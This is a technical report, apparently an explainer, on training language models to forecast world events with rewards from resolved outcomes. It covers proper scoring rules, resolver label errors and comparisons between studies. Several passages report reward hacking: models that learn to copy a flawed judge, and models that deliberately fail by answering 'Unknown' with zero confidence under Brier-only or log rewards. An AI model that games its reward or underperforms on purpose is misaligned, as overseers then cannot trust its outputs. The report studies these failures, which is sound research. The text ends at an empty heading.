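# Training AI on resolved real-world outcomes

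## Predictions, outcomes and the dates that separate them

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text (pretraining), then train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards the ones that score well. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. For most other questions, developers rely on people or a second model to judge which answers are good. In training on resolved real-world outcomes, the model receives news published up to some date and gives a probability that a particular event will happen by a later date. Its score depends on whether the event happened.

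In this report, the student is the model being trained. The resolver is the person, record or model that later determines how a predicted event turned out, and its Yes or No is the outcome label.

The case for this arrangement starts with the problem that a judge who works from the same material as the student can be misled by the same mistakes in it. If the judge puts too much trust in confident official statements, the student can raise its score by doing the same. Further training makes the student better at predicting the judge, but at some point this stops making it better at predicting the world. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to judge models, arguing that they re-evaluate information the student already has, so their biases can pass into the student.

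Some evidence suggests that AI judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined AI judges that had to accept or reject another model's answer. In 14 of 20 experimental settings, at least 70% of the judges' errors were acceptances of a wrong answer, though one pairing of weaker models erred about equally in both directions. This imbalance does not prove that a student could find and exploit the individual mistakes.

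Let *x* be everything the student receives, *J*(*x*) the judge's verdict, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A student rewarded for agreeing with the judge does best by reproducing *J*(*x*), and *x* may contain all it needs to do so. It cannot reproduce *y* in the same way, because *y* depends on things that had not yet happened when *x* was fixed. If the score rewards honest probabilities, the student does best by reporting the probability that *y* = 1 given *x*. Resolvers also make mistakes, and if the student could predict a mistake from *x*, it would again be rewarded for matching a verdict instead of predicting the event.

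### One question, two sets of documents

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one forecasting question in full in an appendix: will representatives of Russia and Ukraine sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026? The prediction date is 3 December 2025, and the student's input may not include any information from after that date. The question resolves to Yes only if representatives of both governments sign a written document by 28 February and official sources or major news outlets confirm it. Informal understandings and unilateral pauses do not count.

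The question comes with ten short summaries of news articles, dated from 21 November to 2 December 2025. Their evidence is mixed. In one, a US official says Ukraine has agreed to a peace deal with only "minor details" left to settle. In another, President Trump mentions a few remaining disagreements. Others report that Vladimir Putin demands Ukrainian troops withdraw from territory Russia claims, and that the EU's foreign policy chief sees no sign Russia is ready for a ceasefire. The instructions tell the student to accept established facts in the summaries and to weigh predictions and expert opinions as evidence. The student then writes out its reasoning and ends with a number between 0 and 1. In December, a judge could have graded that number only by weighing the same ten summaries, so a judge who gave the "minor details" claim a lot of weight would have rewarded the student for doing the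 same.

The resolver settles each question using information published after the prediction date. The ceasefire question follows the procedure of *Future-as-Label*, where the resolver is a fixed language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to news and archives from after that date. The model is not given the student's forecast and does not grade the student's reasoning. The developers discard any question it cannot settle with high confidence.

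The appendix does not give the answer to the ceasefire question, but later reporting leaves little doubt that no ceasefire had been reached. Semafor covered a February round of talks under the headline *Two days of Russia-Ukraine talks yield no major breakthrough*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 2, 2026* describes Russian attacks on many parts of the front on 1 and 2 March. The only ceasefire it mentions is a hypothetical one of two weeks to two months that President Zelensky had raised. About a week later, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Iran war stalls Ukraine-Russia peace talks* (2026), the governments still disagreed on terms. Ukraine wanted to freeze the front line, while Russia insisted that Ukraine first give up the parts of Donbas it held. The talks were still on hold on 19 March, as Reuters reported in *Ukraine peace talks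 paused amid Iran war, Russia's Izvestia says* (2026).

So the label is No. A resolver has to infer that nobody signed anything, because it isn't stated directly in any of these articles. The reports would make no sense if a signed ceasefire existed. The wording of the criteria also matters. In April the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported a temporary Easter truce, which the Kremlin described as a humanitarian measure. If a similar truce had come in February, the answer would have depended on whether both governments had signed a document.

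The Institute for the Study of War's assessment of 30 November 2025 is among the student's ten summaries, and its assessment of 2 March 2026 is the sort of page a resolver would use. Both are the same type of document, and the second is excluded from the student's input only because of its date.

### Why nobody has to wait

The resolution date is the day the outcome became known. If a question with a deadline resolves No, that day is normally the deadline, here 1 March 2026, 88 days after the prediction date. A question can resolve Yes sooner. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by the end of April 2023, which resolved Yes on 20 April.

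Another relevant date is the student's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its pretraining data. The student in the ceasefire example is GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its cutoff as June 2024. A model's knowledge can become sparse well before its cutoff, and *LLMLagBench* (2025), a set of tests for locating where this happens, puts the end of this model's reliable knowledge at September 2023. The later date is safer to use when choosing training questions, since even a few articles from between the two dates might contain an outcome.

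After pretraining, a model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. GPT-OSS-120B therefore has no record of anything after June 2024, so it can be asked to forecast events from the winter of 2025–26 even though their outcomes are already known. Developers can take a question that has already resolved, withhold everything published after the prediction date, and immediately score the model's forecast against the known outcome. Turtel and colleagues did this with 8,041 questions built from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days. A backtest uses the same procedure to measure how well a model predicts past events as if from an earlier date.

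People cannot practise forecasting on past events whose outcomes they already know. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking how likely the Soviet Union's collapse seemed in 1980. Any human who tries to answer already knows that it collapsed.

Recreating the news available on a past date requires a large archive with reliable dates. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting models, uses about 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026, so that a model can search the news as it stood on each forecast date. Even one article dated earlier than it was published could reveal an answer.

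Such failures are called temporal leakage, in which information from after the prediction date reaches the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the input from leakage through pretraining, where the outcome is already in the model's weights. Either kind lets the model read or recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, which inflates its scores.

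### Scores for a probability

Suppose the student gives the ceasefire a probability of 10%. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (*p* − *y*)², so lower is better. The question resolved No, so *y* is 0 and the score is 0.1² = 0.01. If the two governments had signed, *y* would have been 1 and the score 0.9² = 0.81. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, which is the usual baseline for no skill.

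The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and a perfect score is 0. The student's 10% forecast put a 90% probability on No, so it scores ln 0.9, or about −0.11. If the signing had happened, it would have scored ln 0.1, or about −2.30.

The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. They differ most at the extremes. If an event happens after the student gave it 0.1% instead of 10%, the Brier score worsens from 0.81 to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. The log score drops from −2.30 to −6.91, and it has no lower limit as the forecast approaches zero. Turtel and colleagues restrict forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the log score from falling below about −6.9.

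A forecaster is well calibrated if, across many forecasts, events to which it gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this as a single number. It is calculated by sorting the forecasts into groups of similar probability, often ten, and averaging the gaps between each group's average forecast and observed frequency, weighted by group size. Suppose a student gives 10% to 60 events, of which 9 happen (15%), and 70% to another 40, of which 24 happen (60%). The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

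A forecaster can have a low ECE without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 28.5% to every question would have an ECE of zero. The forecaster's Brier score would be about 0.204, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50% but still poor. Researchers therefore usually report ECE alongside a Brier or log score.

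### From scores to training

In reinforcement learning, the student produces an answer, a program computes its score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Nobody has to supply an example answer. Because the student chooses its words partly at random, it can reason about the same question several times and reach different forecasts. Each chain of reasoning, including its final forecast, is called a rollout.

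Turtel and colleagues sample eight rollouts per question. Suppose there are only two for the ceasefire question, with final forecasts of 5% and 30%. If the question resolves No, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.09, and training makes the reasoning that led to 5% more likely and the reasoning that led to 30% less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of this work, compares rollouts on the same question in this way. A single outcome can favour the worse forecast, since an event with a true probability of 5% still happens one time in twenty, and training would then reinforce the reasoning that led to 30%.

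### How the method developed

Researchers removed human judgement from the training signal in stages. In 2022 Zou and colleagues released Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments with a news archive sorted by date. They trained one model towards the average of the crowd's daily forecast and the eventual outcome, reasoning that the crowd's revisions reflect new evidence in a way that a single final result does not. In February 2024 Halawi and colleagues had models write many forecasts, kept those that scored better than the crowd, and trained a model to reproduce them. To curb overconfidence, they discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with it. The crowd was a sensible reference, with a Brier score of 0.149 on their test questions against 0.208 for the best model working without news, but using it limited how far the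 trained model could depart from human opinion. A year later, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) trained a model without the crowd's forecasts. The model wrote two forecasts per question, the outcome determined which was better (after a No, 4% beats 8%), and training shifted the model towards the reasoning behind the better one. In May 2025, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score itself as the reward, first on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A growing share of questions was written automatically. That project added 100,000 of them, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) drew its questions from about 248,000 news articles. In January 2026 *Future-as-Label* described the method in general form, for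 any dated stream of text in which events later resolve. Models wrote the training questions and a model determined the outcomes, so the training labels required neither human forecasts nor human annotation.

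## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

A student cannot know whether an event will happen, so the best it can do is choose a report that scores well on average. Let *q* be the probability of the event given everything the student has received, and *p* the probability it reports. With probability *q* the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *q* it does not happen and the score is *p*². The expected score is therefore

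*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The reported probability *p* affects only (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. The remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself.

If *q* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. A student that rounds 70% up to certainty therefore does worse than one that answers 50%. Reporting 1 still scores better than reporting 0.7 on most individual questions, because in the 70% of cases where the event happens its penalty is 0 instead of 0.09. In the other 30%, its penalty is 1 instead of 0.49, which more than cancels the gain.

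The log score also rewards reporting the honest probability, *q*. Its expected value is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and the slope in *p* is (*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). The slope is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above it, so the maximum is at *p* = *q*. With *q* = 0.7, the honest report scores −0.61 on average, a report of 0.5 scores −0.69, and a report of 0.999 scores −2.07. A report of exactly 1 has an expected score of minus infinity.

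Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), meteorologists, economists and psychologists were already using such rules in the 1970s to assess forecasts.

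### Rewards that permit or encourage overconfidence

A simpler reward would give the student 1 point for being on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. If *q* is 0.7, every report above 0.5 earns 0.7 points on average, whether it is 0.51, 0.7 or 1. The reward is proper because no report earns more on average than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because other reports earn just as much. It therefore does not penalize overconfidence.

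Another intuitive reward, the probability the student gave to what actually happened, is improper. If the student believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1 gives 0.70. Training on this reward would push every forecast above 50% towards 100% and every one below 50% towards zero.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for ordinary question answering by training a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. One version was rewarded only for correct answers. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, but when asked afterwards how confident it was, it almost always gave a figure between 90% and 100%. Its ECE was 0.37. A second version, whose reward also included a Brier term for its stated confidence, had almost the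 same accuracy (62%) and an ECE of 0.03. On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the Brier term.

### How the rules differ

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they charge different amounts for missing it. One way to compare them is through the decisions a forecast might inform. An organiser might cancel an outdoor concert if the chance of a storm is above some threshold *t*. If the true chance is 15% and the forecast is 5%, the error affects only organisers whose thresholds lie between 5% and 15%. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe every proper scoring rule as a weighted mixture of the losses from such decisions. If *w*(*t*) is the weight on threshold *t*, then reporting *p* instead of *q*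 costs, on average,

∫ (*t* − *q*) *w*(*t*) d*t*, taken from *q* to *p*.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score gives threshold *t* a weight of *w*(*t*) = 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. A reward for being on the right side of 50% puts all its weight on that one threshold, so an error that doesn't move the forecast across 50% does not change the reward. A rule is strictly proper only if it puts some weight on every interval of probabilities, however narrow.

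These weights matter most for rare events. Under the Brier score, reporting 46% for an event with a true probability of 50% adds 0.0016 to the expected penalty, and so does reporting 1% when the true probability is 5%. Under the log score, the first error adds about 0.003 and the second about 0.041, roughly 13 times as much. Developers who care about the difference between a 1% and a 5% risk therefore have a reason to prefer the log score.

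The log score also penalizes exaggeration more than caution. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 80% raises the expected penalty by 0.028 and reporting 60% raises it by 0.022, whereas the Brier score's expected penalty rises by 0.01 in either case. Such asymmetries can affect how confident trained models are. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer questions and state their confidence, using rewards that ranged from lenient to harsh on overconfidence. Models trained with more lenient rewards generally ended up more confident relative to their accuracy. The exception was one model on one mathematics dataset, where many badly formatted answers lowered the accuracy.

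Because the log score, unlike the Brier score, has no worst possible value, a single confident mistake can also outweigh many good forecasts.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score combines two different abilities: stating probabilities that match observed frequencies, and telling likely events from unlikely ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. As Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets it out, the first step is to group the forecasts by their stated probability. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, all with the value *P*ₖ, and the events in it happen with frequency *f*ₖ. The frequency over all the questions is *f*. Then

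Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability is the average of (*f*ₖ − *P*ₖ)², weighted by group size;
- resolution is the average of (*f*ₖ − *f*)², weighted in the same way;
- uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*).

The reliability term measures the gap between forecasts and frequencies, so a lower value is better, despite the term's name. High resolution is good because it means the forecaster has sorted events into groups with different frequencies. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions.

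The earlier calibration example had 60 forecasts of 10%, of which 9 came true (15%), and 40 forecasts of 70%, of which 24 came true (60%). Overall, 33% of the events happened. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0055. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.18² + 0.4 × 0.27² = 0.0486, and uncertainty is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.2211. The Brier score is 0.0055 − 0.0486 + 0.2211 = 0.178.

Siegert shows that reliability and resolution are each also the difference between the scores of two sets of forecasts. Replacing every 10% with 15% and every 70% with 60% would improve the score from 0.178 to 0.1725, and the difference of 0.0055 is the reliability term. Answering 33% to everything would score 0.2211, which is the uncertainty term. The corrected forecasts score better than this by 0.0486, which is the resolution term. When forecasts take many different values, researchers have to sort them into bins, and the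 three terms may then not combine to give exactly the original score.

Reliability is easier to acquire than resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. In guidance on checking weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. For example, if a model's 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time, a conversion table can fix them by changing 70% to 60%, but a table can't help the model tell likely events from unlikely ones if its 70% and 10% forecasts come true equally often.

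The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If 5% of events happen, a forecaster who always answers 5% scores 0.0475, which would be an outstanding result on questions where half the events happen.

### Five rules on the same questions

The mathematics shows which report is best, but not what a model will learn from limited training. In the paper that contains the ceasefire question, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five strictly proper rules. They trained on 7,076 questions and held out 965 for testing. Each run used the same starting model, data, settings and number of training steps, so only the reward differed.

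Three of the rules were the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the forecast probability. It always lies between 0 and 1 and gives somewhat more weight to thresholds near 50%. The other two rules, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), belong to a family in which the weight *w*(*t*) at threshold *t* is proportional to *t*^(α−1) × (1 − *t*)^(β−1). Developers can set α and β to choose which probabilities matter most. Beta(2,8) has its greatest weight at 12.5%. Beta(8,8) is concentrated around 50%, and its weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%.

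The researchers sampled five forecasts per test question and scored all of them. The table includes the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Tokens are the word fragments a model writes in.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Average tokens per response |
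|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training with each rule improved on the original model by more than chance would explain. With the Brier reward, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in Brier score runs from 0.012 to 0.031. Always answering 28.5%, the overall rate at which the events happen, gives a Brier score of 0.204. The original model scored 0.018 better than that and the Brier-trained model 0.039 better, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over this baseline.

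Beta(8,8) did worst, with an ECE not far below the original model's. This may be because its weights make it barely distinguish between a forecast of 5% and one of 15%, and many good forecasts are low because most of these events did not happen.

The other four rules are hard to rank. The Brier-trained model leads the log-trained one by 0.0005, about a fortieth of what either gained from training. When the researchers scored a single forecast per question instead of five, Beta(2,8) did slightly better than the rest. They also repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each to see how much results vary between otherwise identical runs. Log training then had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reverses the order in the table, and the average AUC was identical. Log training still did better on the log score, with its worst run narrowly beating the best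 Brier run. Its average ECE was also lower, 0.043 against 0.066, though individual runs overlapped.

The models differed more clearly in the kinds of error that remained. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that divides a change in Brier score into the effects of bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the variation that does not. For the log-trained model, they estimated that lower bias removed 6.1% of the original Brier score, lower noise 2.6% and better information 1.3%. For the Brier-trained model, they estimated 5.8% from bias, 0.4% from noise and 3.7% from information. Beta(8,8) training increased noise. Across the three seeds, log training consistently produced less noise and bias than Brier training, but also less information.

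Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their noise but cannot add information that none of them contains, so it should help the noisier Brier-trained model more. It did in the main runs, where taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. Someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer the less noisy log-trained model. However, the percentages are estimates from a model of the forecasts, and their sums differ from the observed improvements by one to two percentage points, which is as large as some of the differences between rules.

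Bias was the largest component under every rule. The original model's forecasts were too high, and training lowered them. Only 27.0% of the training questions had resolved Yes, close to the 28.5% in the test set, so part of the improvement may come from learning that the events in this kind of question usually do not happen. That part would shrink, or even make forecasts worse, on questions that resolve Yes much more often.

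The comparison covers one model, one dataset and one group of settings, which the researchers did not tune for each rule. The spherical and beta results each come from a single seed. The Beta(8,8) model generated about seven times as many tokens as the spherical one, so the runs did not use equal amounts of computation. Some versions of the training algorithm also rescale rewards in ways that can distort a proper score.

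The log score worked less well for Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. Mantic trained the same model on about 10,000 questions and reported in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines, that training was more stable with the Brier score. It gave no figures for the difference but suggested that a bounded reward produces less erratic updates. Two examples show how this could happen. If two rollouts forecast 40% and 60%, their log scores differ by 0.41 whichever way the question resolves. If two rollouts forecast 1% and 5% and the event happens, their log scores differ by 1.61, so the surprise has about four times the influence of the more ordinary question. With the Brier score, the differences are 0.20 and 0.08. Turtel and colleagues' limits on extreme forecasts also cap the largest differences in log score, which may have helped their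 runs with it.

### Scoring answers in free text

Many questions about the future can't be answered Yes or No. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the project that wrote its questions from news articles, trained a model called OpenForecaster to answer them. One sample question is who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives one answer and its confidence *c* that the answer is right. A second model checks whether the answer means the same as the recorded outcome, so that a middle name or a different spelling doesn't count as an error.

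The score is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, where *c* is the student's stated confidence. A student that names Yulia Svyrydenko, who got the job, with 60% confidence scores 0.84. If someone else had been confirmed, it would have scored −0.36. A confidence of zero always scores 0. The researchers derived this score from the multi-outcome Brier score by assuming the student gives zero probability to every answer it does not name. They acknowledge that this assumption is not strictly correct, since a student may well consider several candidates possible.

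If the chosen answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score is 2*qc* − *c*² = *q*² − (*c* − *q*)². The student again does best by reporting honest confidence, *c* = *q*, which gives an expected score of *q*². The student also has an incentive to name the most likely answer, because *q*² rises with *q*, but this incentive is very weak on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for writing "Unknown" with no confidence.

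*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* compared three rewards: accuracy (1 point for a right answer), the Brier-type score, and the sum of the two. On a validation set of 207 questions, the model trained on accuracy alone had a negative Brier-type score, which is worse than if it had always given zero confidence. Training on the Brier-type score alone fixed this and also raised accuracy, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. The combined reward reduced that share to about 4%, produced the highest accuracy of the three, and gave as good a Brier-type score as training on that score alone.

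Adding a fixed bonus for correct answers to a proper score leaves honest confidence optimal. Once the student has chosen an answer, the answer's chance of being right is *q* whatever confidence *c* the student states, so the bonus adds the same expected amount to every report. The expected combined reward is *q* + *q*² − (*c* − *q*)², which is still highest at *c* = *q*. Damani and colleagues proved that the same holds for any proper rule. The bonus does make a good guess worth more. With honest confidence, an answer with a 10% chance of being right now earns 0.11 on average instead of 0.01.

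The size of the bonus determines whether the student also has a reason to give its best answer. The table below shows what a student earns on average from an answer with probability *q* of being right if it states its confidence honestly.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | *q*, at any confidence |
| Ordinary Brier score, made negative | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −*q*(1 − *q*) |
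| Brier-type score for free text | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | *q*² |
| Accuracy plus Brier-type score | 2 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | *q* + *q*² |

With the ordinary Brier score, a model can get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to do this. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and text questions with the Brier score or the log score as the only reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero in every case, and it typically answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Yes-or-No forecasting does not have this problem, because the question fixes the event that the model assigns a probability to. OpenForecaster therefore used the ordinary Brier score for its Yes-or-No questions.

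Tan and colleagues worked out how large the Brier term's weight, *k*, can be before a model earns more reward by failing on purpose. Suppose a right answer given with confidence *c* earns 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*kc*². A model that honestly reports its chance *q* of being right then earns *q* − *kq*(1 − *q*) on average. This rises with *q* over the whole range only if *k* is at most 1. OpenForecaster's combined reward is twice the version with *k* = ½, so it is well within the limit. At *k* = 2, the model does better to fail on purpose whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. Compared with training for correctness alone, this setting cut accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. It did almost no damage on the original HotpotQA, so a model does not always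 learn to exploit a flawed reward.

The log score is riskier in this role because its penalty has no limit, so no fixed bonus can always offset it. With a bonus of 1, a model scores better on average by deliberately failing whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, which would include most hard forecasting questions. Damani and colleagues tested this by having a model guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. Under the log reward, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero. The Brier version guessed correctly 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log version did not collapse and answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, against 62.1% for the Brier version. Tan and colleagues calculate that the best answer is always worth giving if the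 reward limits how extreme the stated confidence can be and gives the log term a smaller weight.

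## Which label errors average out and which the student learns

A proper scoring rule compares the student's forecast with the outcome label, which is what the resolver recorded. If the resolver makes mistakes, the student does best by reporting the probability that the resolver will record a Yes, which may differ from the probability that the event will happen.

Let *X* be everything the student receives and *Z* the later evidence that only the resolver sees. *Y* is what really happened and *L* is the label, each 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The algebra that makes *q* the best report for a true outcome works for any quantity that is either 0 or 1, so the best report for the label is

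*m*(*X*) = P(*L* = 1 | *X*).

This splits the label into two parts, *L* = *m*(*X*) + *ε*, where *ε* averages zero for every possible *X*. The student cannot predict *ε*, which makes individual scores better or worse by luck and matters less as questions accumulate. It can learn everything in *m*(*X*), including the resolver's predictable mistakes. If *q*(*X*) is the true probability P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the error it learns is

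*m*(*X*) − *q*(*X*) = P(*L* = 1 and *Y* = 0 | *X*) − P(*L* = 0 and *Y* = 1 | *X*).

This is how often the resolver records a false Yes minus how often it records a false No, among questions that look the same to the student.

If a judge's verdict depends on *X* alone, *ε* is zero, so a capable student can copy the judge exactly. Adding randomness to the judge doesn't help, because the student then learns how often the judge answers Yes. Using a resolver helps because *Z* contains evidence about *Y* that *X* lacks. If the resolver finds nothing relevant in *Z* and falls back on how plausible the event seemed, it is acting as a judge on that question.

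*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measured how much optimising against a flawed judge lowers the true quality of answers. An adversary searched for highly rated answers to 40 tasks. With a reliable checker, its answers reached a true score of 0.869. With a learned judge that stayed fixed, it settled within about 15 steps on answers the judge overrated, and its true score stuck at 0.178. Repeatedly refitting the judge to settled outcomes corrected some of its mistakes. The true score then reached 0.297 and was still rising, but it remained far below the score with the reliable checker.

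### Conditions for the argument

If the student can search for news, *X* depends partly on its own choices. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proper score still gives the right incentive, provided no information about the outcome leaks into the archive. The student's expected excess loss over an ideal reader of the whole archive is the sum of an information gap, which better searching reduces, and a reporting gap, which better judgement reduces. Suppose the articles it finds support a forecast of 70%, but the rest of the archive would raise this to 90% in half of such cases and lower it to 50% in the other half. Under the Brier score, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04. If the student reports 60% instead of 70%, the reporting gap adds 0.1² = 0.01.

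The forecast must also not influence the event or the label, a condition that fails when people act on predictions. The noise averages out only over fresh questions. A student that sees the same question many times can memorise its label, and the best forecast for a memorised label is 0 or 1. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that forecasts can drift towards these extremes after enough passes over the data, and they suggest stopping training early.

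Some surprises affect many questions at once. A financial crisis that nobody could have predicted from *X* might push the outcomes of hundreds of economic questions in the same direction. Its effect would average out over many decades of questions, but student models learn from the short period after their training cutoff. For example, Lee and colleagues say that a model trained on economic indicators from a boom may forecast poorly in a downturn.

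### Even and uneven resolver errors

Let *a* be the rate at which the resolver records Yes for events that did not happen, and *b* the rate at which it records No for events that did. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the probability of a Yes label is then

*m* = (1 − *b*)*q* + *a*(1 − *q*).

Suppose *a* is 2% and *b* is 10%, whatever the question. An event with a true probability of 70% gets a Yes label with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.636, so the student learns to forecast 63.6%. The formula simplifies to *m* = 0.02 + 0.88*q*, which gives:

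| True probability | Forecast the student learns |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 46.0% |
| 70% | 63.6% |
| 95% | 85.6% |

More likely events still get higher forecasts as long as the error rates are constant and add up to less than 100%. A developer who has measured the rates can also recover the true probability, which is (*m* − 0.02)/0.88. Without that correction, the relative error is largest for rare events. For example, the student forecasts nearly 3% for an event with a 1% chance.

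Suppose the resolver never records a false Yes, but misses 2% of events in countries with heavy press coverage and 40% in countries with little. An event with a true probability of 50% in a well-covered country gets a Yes label 49% of the time. An event with a true probability of 70% in a little-covered country gets one 42% of the time. The question names the country, so the student can learn this difference. It will then rank the likelier event below the less likely one and give the likelier event a probability below 50%. Training on more questions of the same kind only brings that forecast closer to 42%.

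A test on held-out questions will not reveal the problem if the same resolver labels them. Measured against those labels, a forecast of 42% has an expected Brier score of 0.244, which beats the 0.322 for the correct forecast of 70% because lower is better. Measured against what really happened, the 70% forecast is better, with an expected score of 0.210 compared with 0.288. If the student can search, training would also reward it for looking up how much press coverage a country gets, since this helps predict the label.

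Menon and colleagues show that errors that vary with the question still preserve the order of forecasts if mistakes are most common for events near 50% and the error rates for Yes and No meet a further condition. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. They also consider errors that vary with the question but are equally likely for Yes and No. If such errors affect fewer than half the labels for every kind of question, each forecast stays on the correct side of 50%. Forecasts can still cross other thresholds. With a 10% error rate, a true probability of 10% becomes a forecast of 18%, which matters to anyone who takes precautions against risks above 15%. Mistakes caused by missing press coverage may not fit either pattern, because coverage depends on where an event happens, not how uncertain it was.

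### Whether resolver errors are only noise

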